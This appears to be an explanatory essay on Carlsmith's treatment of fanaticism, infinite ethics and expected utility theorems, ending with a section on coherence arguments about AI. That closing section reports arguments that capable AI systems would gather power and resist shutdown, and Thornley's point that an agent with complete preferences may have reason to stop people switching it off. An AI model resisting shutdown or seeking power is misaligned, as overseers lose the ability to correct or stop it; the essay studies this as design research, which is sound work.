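Particular cases make timidity look less like common sense. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. You can change it so that a win saves 10,000, except that one win in 100 saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. You can then repeat the change, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and taking one life off the consolation prize. After 1,000 rounds, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise save nobody. If every round was an improvement, a large enough prize made up for the fall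 from 10% to 9.9%. We can build a similar series against any other case of timidity.

A ceiling on value, the most natural explanation for timidity, has odd effects of its own. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world may already be so close to the ceiling that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would achieve almost nothing. A ceiling can also encourage acting on unlikely possibilities. Suppose the historians of a utopia can't quite rule out that its happy past is a fabrication, and its citizens can either help everyone alive or help a few people only if the past was really terrible. With a low enough ceiling, the second option may be better, because benefits would count for much more in a world with a terrible past.

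Wilkinson argues in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) that problems like these should lead us to accept fanaticism. In a practical example from Harris's *Summary* of the paper, you can give £1,500 either to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or to a project to simulate brains, which could let valuable life continue indefinitely but is probably physically impossible. Wilkinson argues that people who reject such long shots on principle must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or give absurd importance to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must also depend on remote events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

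In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) found that the general principles behind the arguments from remote events are inconsistent with fanaticism itself, though restricted versions of those principles can still support it. So the arguments are less decisive than they look, but they still have some force. *Ethics* published Wilkinson's paper in 2022 and a critical response, Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024), in its January 2025 issue.

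In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) finds that a fully general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three modest principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. But Tarsney needs considerably stronger assumptions to argue for even a weak form of fanaticism.

### Ignoring small chances, or capping utility

Another response is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. "Ten more happy years" might have a probability of 1/2, while each exact way of spending those years has a probability close to zero. If we describe the future in enough detail, every outcome falls below the threshold, and we would ignore them all.

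Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of description, but the rule's verdicts still change abruptly at the threshold. A probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a probability just above it of creating one. The rule also still allows some very unlikely gambles. If the threshold is 0.00001, a probability of 0.000011 can justify giving up any sure good, provided the prize is large enough.

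Carlsmith tentatively prefers bounded utility. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Robert Aumann argued for an upper bound because without one, however small the chance of a prize, you would give up a long and happy life for that chance if the prize were good enough. Aumann thought this very unreasonable.

It is hard to decide where to put the ceiling. Suppose saving *n* lives is worth *n*/(*n* + *c*), where a larger *c* makes the curve flatten later. B (a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives) then beats A (saving one life for certain) whenever *c* is more than 110. If *c* is 1,000, we choose B but refuse to give up one certain life for any gamble with less than a 1-in-1,001 chance of success, however many lives it could save. If *c* is a billion, that cutoff falls to about one in a billion. Carlsmith wants to accept gambles at 1% and reject those at "Pascalian" probabilities,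 but he says he doesn't know how to tell the difference, and choosing a value for *c* would set a cutoff without justifying it.

A different problem arises if utility has no upper limit, because a gamble can then be better than any prize it offers. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. So whatever you win, you would rather have someone else's unplayed ticket, even though it is no better than yours was before you played it.

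Beckstead and Thomas build a similar gamble from recklessness alone. They show that reckless people who keep transitivity must give up one of two very plausible principles. The first is that gamble A is better than gamble B if A is better than every possible outcome of B. The second is that A is at least as good as B if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens. Paul Christiano's post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), which Carlsmith links to, proves a similar conflict between unbounded utility and dominance for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

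These are serious problems for anyone who puts no upper limit on utility. Bounded utility is a reasonable guess, though far from a comfortable one, because it avoids these problems and its own mostly appear in choices among outcomes that are already extremely good or extremely bad.

### The red button and the lizard

Infinite prizes produce a more extreme fanaticism. In *On infinite ethics*, you live in a finite world where everyone is miserable, and you have two buttons. The blue one is certain to create a vast utopia that lasts for trillions of years. The red one has a one-in-Graham's-number chance of creating a utopia that lasts forever. (Graham's number is finite, but far too large to write out in ordinary digits.)

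If the infinite utopia has infinite utility, the red button is the better choice however small its chance of success, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Dividing that probability by Graham's number again would change nothing. The red button would still be better if it also tortured any finite number of kittens, since infinity minus any finite amount is infinity. For someone who simply adds up pleasure, the immortal lizard of the "four types" view would be as good a prize as the utopia.

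Beckstead and Thomas reach the same result without multiplying by infinity, so objecting that expected utility theory was never meant for infinite numbers doesn't avoid it. For any sure finite good, a reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some enormous finite prize. An infinite prize is better still, so that person must also prefer the same tiny chance of it to the sure good.

A finite fanatic can claim never to have faced a gamble with the right odds and prizes. Carlsmith doubts this excuse, but says an infinite fanatic can't even offer it. Any positive probability of an infinite prize is enough, and that possibility is always there, so an infinite fanatic would kiss their children only for the sake of the lizard or something at least as large.

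A ceiling on utility would prevent this. If no outcome can score above 1, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any outcome, finite or infinite, adds at most a trillionth to expected utility. We would still need a way to decide which infinite worlds deserve the higher scores.

### Do infinite payoffs deserve any probability?

Carlsmith objects to giving infinite payoffs a probability of exactly zero as a possible way to avoid these problems. He points out that a probability of zero stays at zero whatever you observe, so nothing could ever count as evidence for them. We also can't be certain that new physics won't make them achievable.

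Carlsmith's other route to infinite payoffs is the link between your choice and those of infinitely many near-copies of you, which doesn't need new physics. His best guess is that the correct decision theory counts this "acausal" influence. He hasn't studied the cosmology himself, but understands that an infinite universe is somewhere between plausible and probable. So he gives a substantial probability to all his actions having infinite effects, and ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't rule that out.

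Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, argue that the value at stake in our decisions is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light limits economic growth, and the physics of information sets a much larger but still finite limit on value more broadly.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Manheim complained that it didn't engage with these arguments and called the topic a waste of effort. He pointed out that most past changes in physics have added constraints rather than removed them. He also argued that people with limited time should require more than a non-zero probability before taking an idea seriously, especially one that attracts attention because it is fun.

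Carlsmith replied that he had already accepted that our causal influence is probably finite, but that this could be wrong and we might also have acausal influence. He added that ethical theories usually aim to cover physically impossible cases too, and that we have clear intuitions about some infinite cases. Manheim was unconvinced and saw no reason to trust intuitions about cases so far from the ones that produced them.

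Manheim's point about limited time is a good reason for most people to work on something else. But the infinite fanatic's argument still holds if there is even a small probability that current physics is wrong. And even if there is a limit on what we can cause, our choices might still matter as evidence about people beyond our reach.

A more radical objection, held by philosophers of mathematics known as ultrafinitists, is that infinities don't exist at all. Carlsmith agrees that ethics needn't cover every strange hypothesis, such as that the universe is a square circle. But he thinks infinite worlds are far more credible than that, because respectable cosmologies describe them. He also repeats Bostrom's warning that people who assume infinities away would refuse to fund research on hypotheses that involve them, and would insist that the universe is finite no matter how much evidence they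 saw against it.

### What to do now

Carlsmith would rather help humanity survive and grow wiser than act on infinite ethics now, partly because he doesn't think a few more papers will give us an answer. A full answer might need most of mathematics, physics and philosophy, perhaps in terms people today couldn't understand. But he expects future people to take infinite benefits and harms seriously, and perhaps to be horrified that we didn't.

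For now, Carlsmith would be nervous about anyone who did something drastic because of infinite ethics. His examples include leaving a job in biosecurity to help humanity break out of a simulation, and converting to Catholicism because it seems slightly more likely to be true than other religions.

Having infinite influence might not change our priorities much. If many distant people act as you do, improving your surroundings may be evidence that infinitely many other places are improving too. Carlsmith doubts it would be that simple, because our choices might also be correlated with those of beings very unlike us.

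An infinite fanatic could accept much of this advice, since a wiser civilisation would presumably be more likely to achieve something infinite. But the fanatic would care about the present only as a means to that end. Carlsmith thinks we can recognise that infinite stakes matter enormously without becoming indifferent to finite ones, though he admits we may never find a theory that justifies this.

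## What do the theorems behind expected utility prove about people and AI agents?

The theorems in the last two parts of "On expected utility" start from general conditions on a person's preferences or beliefs, whereas the coin-flip and urn arguments rely on particular judgements about saving lives. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these theorems in the 1940s.

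### Four conditions and a scale

Carlsmith sets the theorem in heaven, where God is about to create a world and asks you to choose between lotteries over a finite menu of worlds. Coins and spinning wheels supply the probabilities, so nobody disputes them. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer X to Z.
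- Independence: you prefer X to Y exactly when you prefer a chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you would risk Z to get X instead of Y if the risk were small enough, and you would keep Y if the chance of X were small enough.

Your preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a utility such that you always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

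The main step in the proof is assigning a utility to each outcome. Suppose you prefer puppies to frogs, frogs to flowers and flowers to mud. Puppies, the best outcome, have a utility of 1, and mud, the worst, has a utility of 0. The utility of frogs is the chance of puppies that would make a gamble between puppies and mud exactly as good, to you, as frogs. If that chance is 80%, frogs have a utility of 0.8. If the chance that makes the gamble as good as flowers is 10%, flowers have a utility of 0.1.

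Independence lets us take a lottery with a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers, and replace each prize with the puppies-or-mud gamble that you like equally well. This gives you a (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.31 chance of puppies and mud otherwise, so the original lottery has a utility of 0.31, which is also its expected utility. We can rank all lotteries this way, because Independence also implies that you prefer a higher chance of puppies when the alternative is mud. For example, we can arrange a 90% chance and a 50% chance so that they differ in only 40% of cases, and in those cases the first gives you puppies and the second gives you mud.

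Utility here describes which gambles you would accept, so the theorem can't settle whether you should save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who would give up the certain rescue only for at least a 2% chance of saving the 1,000 can refuse the gamble without violating any axiom. Carlsmith accepts this, and he thinks that choosing a long shot means deciding that the prize is worth it.

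### Are the conditions reasonable?

The usual defence of Transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone with circular preferences will pay for each swap around the circle and end up with their original option and less money. But some circular preferences look sensible. You might prefer mountaineering to staying at home because staying would be cowardly, Rome to mountaineering because Rome is cultured, and home to Rome because you don't really like holidays. Carlsmith replies that staying at home after turning down mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome happen in different worlds. Once these are listed as separate options, the preferences are no longer circular.

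People often violate Independence, most famously in the Allais paradox. Many would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so under Independence their preference shouldn't change. Carlsmith isn't very worried, because he thinks any fear or regret should count as part of the outcome, and getting nothing may be worse if you turned down a certain million.

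That reply works for people who dread regret, but it doesn't cover someone who follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory and breaks Independence without feeling any regret. Redescribing outcomes also weakens the axioms, because if every difference in circumstances can make a new outcome, almost no pattern of choices breaks them.

Continuity implies that you would accept some risk of death to eat at a better restaurant. That is less strange than it sounds, because the risk can be as small as you like, and walking a few blocks already carries one. But Continuity fails for infinite values. Someone who values heaven infinitely, but cookies and mud only finitely, would take any chance of heaven, with mud otherwise, over guaranteed cookies. So nobody can use this theorem to defend pressing the red button for an infinite utopia. The money-pump argument is also weaker here, because someone who violates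 Continuity might pay $5 to remove even the tiniest risk of torture, which isn't a sure loss.

Another argument for expected utility starts from separability, which means that how you rank what happens in some places doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. With three planets, for example, you can choose an improvement on the first as your unit, then find improvements on the other two that you value equally. Because the planets are separable, these improvements stay equally valuable whatever happens elsewhere, so moving units between planets doesn't change the overall value. Scores of (1, 5, 9) are therefore as good as (9, 4, 2), which is better than (3, 4, 2) because the first planet is better off and the others are the same. The same reasoning shows that the larger total always wins. If we replace the planets with equally likely results of a coin flip or wheel spin, and it doesn't matter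 which result goes with which prize, adding up across them gives expected utility. The proof also needs outcomes to be available in fine enough gradations. Martin Peterson's "direct argument" takes both probabilities and utilities as given, but it assumes that a fixed gain in one outcome can always make up for a fixed loss in another equally likely one, which is impossible if utility has a ceiling.

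### Where do the probabilities come from?

People agree on the probability that a coin lands heads, but they disagree about whether a claim like "humans will walk on Mars before 2100" has a probability. Carlsmith suggests imagining that God lets you choose between getting an ice cream if the claim is true and getting one if a ball drawn from an urn is red. Your probability for the claim is the fraction of red balls at which you don't care which offer you get.

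Some people would rather always bet on the urn than assign a probability to humans reaching Mars. But then they would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of winning an ice cream by betting on the urn to getting an ice cream if humans reach Mars, and also to getting one if humans don't. Together, those two choices give up a certain ice cream for a two-in-a-billion chance of one.

The more famous argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose you will buy or sell, at a price you consider fair, a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. You price "Trump wins the next election" at $0.30, "Biden wins" at $0.30, and "Trump or Biden wins" at $0.70. A bookmaker buys the first two tickets from you for $0.60 and sells you the third for $0.70. If either man wins, you pay out $1 and collect $1. If neither wins, no more money changes hands. Either way you lose $0.10, because your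 prices break the rule that when two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

A reader of Carlsmith's fourth part pointed out that an agent who refuses every trade can't lose to a bookmaker, even if it doesn't assign probabilities. Carlsmith's main complaint is that asking what fraction of a dollar you would pay for a chance of a dollar already assumes something close to expected utility.

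Cox's theorem starts with numerical degrees of plausibility instead of bets. It assumes, for example, that the plausibility of "not X" depends only on the plausibility of X, and falls as X becomes more plausible. A few such conditions imply that the numbers can be rescaled into ordinary probabilities, though Carlsmith notes that some published versions have gaps and says he doesn't fully understand the proof.

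### Two farms

The Complete Class Theorem links probabilities to avoiding waste. In Carlsmith's example, you value only apples, and you have an empty field but don't know which of two farms it is on. On the normal farm, you get ten of whichever crop you plant. On the weird farm, planting apples gives five carrots and planting carrots gives five apples. You may choose at random what to plant.

| Policy | Apples on the weird farm | Apples on the normal farm | Expected apples if the weird farm has probability 2/3 |
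|---|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Plant carrots | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Toss a coin between them | 2.5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one farm without doing worse on the other. On a graph with the weird farm on the horizontal axis and the normal farm on the vertical one, these policies form a straight line from (0, 10) to (5, 0), given by 2*x* + *y* = 10. Dividing the coefficients 2 and 1 by their sum turns them into probabilities of 2/3 for the weird farm and 1/3 for the normal one. With those probabilities, every policy on the line yields an expected 10/3 apples, the highest available. In general, the theorem links Pareto-optimality with maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every world a nonzero chance.

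Carlsmith objects that the theorem starts with a utility function and values a coin toss between crops by its expected yield, so it assumes part of what people use it to support. It also doesn't require you to maximise expected utility with the probabilities you actually have. If you are 99% sure you are on the normal farm, planting carrots gives you an expected 0.05 apples instead of 9.9. Planting carrots is still Pareto-optimal, because no other choice does better on the weird farm.

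His most striking objection concerns a person who stabs a pencil into their own eye. If one possible world contains gods who give the greatest possible reward for this, no other policy does as well in that world, so the stabbing is Pareto-optimal. With enough strange worlds, any action could be Pareto-optimal. Carlsmith still counts the theorem as a point in favour of expected utility, since it rules out many policies in simple cases. That seems generous, because the stabbing is foolish on the grounds that the gods almost certainly don't exist, and the theorem doesn't rule out believing that they do.

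### The dispute over Completeness

Completeness is the axiom that matters most in the debate about AI. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains how someone can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Suppose you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it to the album. If you still have no preference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. You prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but you have no preference between either of them and the album. Having to pick one doesn't give you a preference, because you can pick arbitrarily.

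Carlsmith objects that gaps in your preferences leave you open to the same kind of money pump as incomparable infinite worlds. You could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar. Refusing to swap things you can't compare would prevent this, but if you started with the egg alone, you would miss the chance to gain a dollar by swapping the egg for the album and then the album for the egg and the dollar.

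Carlsmith also thinks it is too passive to have gaps in your preferences, where you neither prefer one option nor are indifferent between them. In his example, if you won't choose between two of God's lotteries, God throws them to his dog, Fido, and goes with the one Fido drools on more. That is fine if you are indifferent, but Carlsmith asks why you would let the dog decide if you aren't.

Thornley turns refusing the last trade into a general policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you turned down earlier. You can still trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg with a dollar. If your strict preferences are transitive, you know which trades are coming, and you can plan ahead, the policy never makes you act against your preferences. It could do so only if every option you had left were worse than something you had turned down, and planning ahead would have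 kept you out of that position.

An agent that follows this policy can have gaps in its preferences without being led into a sure loss. Two people who hold the same album and face the same offer may still choose differently because of what each gave up before, which Carlsmith would probably dislike. But his complaint about Fido is about what kind of agent to be, and people who think some goods can't be compared have no obvious reason to share it. They may also have good reasons for leaving gaps, such as the conflict between Pareto and Permutation Invariance in infinite worlds.

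In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to defend all four axioms as requirements of rationality. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness. If the argument for Completeness fails, the other three arguments don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

### From theorems to AI

Carlsmith sets aside the dispute about AI, for which he cites Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo and Katja Grace.

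The disputed argument starts from the claim that any agent who doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser will sometimes choose a plan that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Proponents conclude that very capable AI systems would act like expected utility maximisers, because they would avoid such plans. They usually add that these systems would pursue goals, gather power and resources, and resist being shut down.

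Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only beliefs. The Complete Class Theorem is about avoiding worse policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Some defenders reply that "coherence theorem" is a loose name for any result that links avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. Many such results exist, but the argument about AI needs one that implies expected utility maximization.

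Shah's objection, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), would apply even if there were such a theorem. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history. We could construct a utility function like this for any behaviour, so we learn nothing about what a system will do from the fact that it maximises *some* utility function.

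Carlsmith considers the same worry about people and objects, that any behaviour can be read as maximising some preference. A rock might be maximising a preference for sitting still, and a madman a preference for twitching in exactly this way. Someone who pays to swap an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple might simply like apples more on the third trade than on the first. Carlsmith responds by separating the question of what a system's preferences are, if it has any, from the question of whether a given set of preferences fits expected utility. The second question isn't trivial, since circular preferences never fit. The rock and the madman can be described as maximisers only because we don't know what they prefer, if anything. If God offered the madman one button for a world in which he twitches and another for a world in which he is healthy, he would twitch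 until he hit one of them rather than reliably press the first.

Carlsmith doesn't try to explain how to find out what a system prefers, which is the harder problem for AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, assumes that at least some systems have real internal preferences. One of Grace's examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these purchases. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

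Grace expects this kind of pressure to come from the system itself, its makers and competition. The likely result is a system that wastes less and pursues the same aims more effectively, not one that happens to value twitching. This is a good answer to Shah if the question is what AI systems will probably be like. But it doesn't establish how strong the pressure is, and Grace admits that the pressure hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

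The pressure to maximize expected utility may well be limited. An agent loses money to a money pump only if someone offers it the trades, and a swindler can cheat even a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it. Calculating expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world takes far too much computation. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive, and the companies survive. So competition may push AI systems to only approximate expected utility maximization, and mainly in situations they often face.

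Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can fall well short of the axioms. When prompted to choose between actions, they can make circular choices, and the probabilities they state can be open to a Dutch book. One explanation is that a model trained to predict text estimates which statement about probability is likely to come next, rather than how likely the event is. Circular answers may not reveal circular preferences, because a model may answer without having any stable preference. But if an agent built on such a model spends money according to those answers, its owner has the same reason to fix it as the owner of Grace's assistant has.

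None of the theorems implies that an agent cares about results in the world; it might care only about performing certain actions. Training is a better reason to expect AI agents to care about results. Developers already reward AI systems for results, such as answers that a computer can check, and this could produce systems that plan for outcomes whether or not they satisfy all four axioms.

Perhaps developers should even avoid giving agents complete preferences. In a comment on LessWrong, Thornley considers an agent that is meant to be useful without having a preference about being shut down. To be useful, it must prefer some plans to others. If its preferences are complete and transitive, an agent that is indifferent between shutdown and an adequate plan must prefer a better plan to shutdown. It then has a reason to stop people from switching it off whenever the better plan is available.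 An agent with a preferential gap could prefer the better plan to the adequate one and still have no preference between either plan and shutdown.
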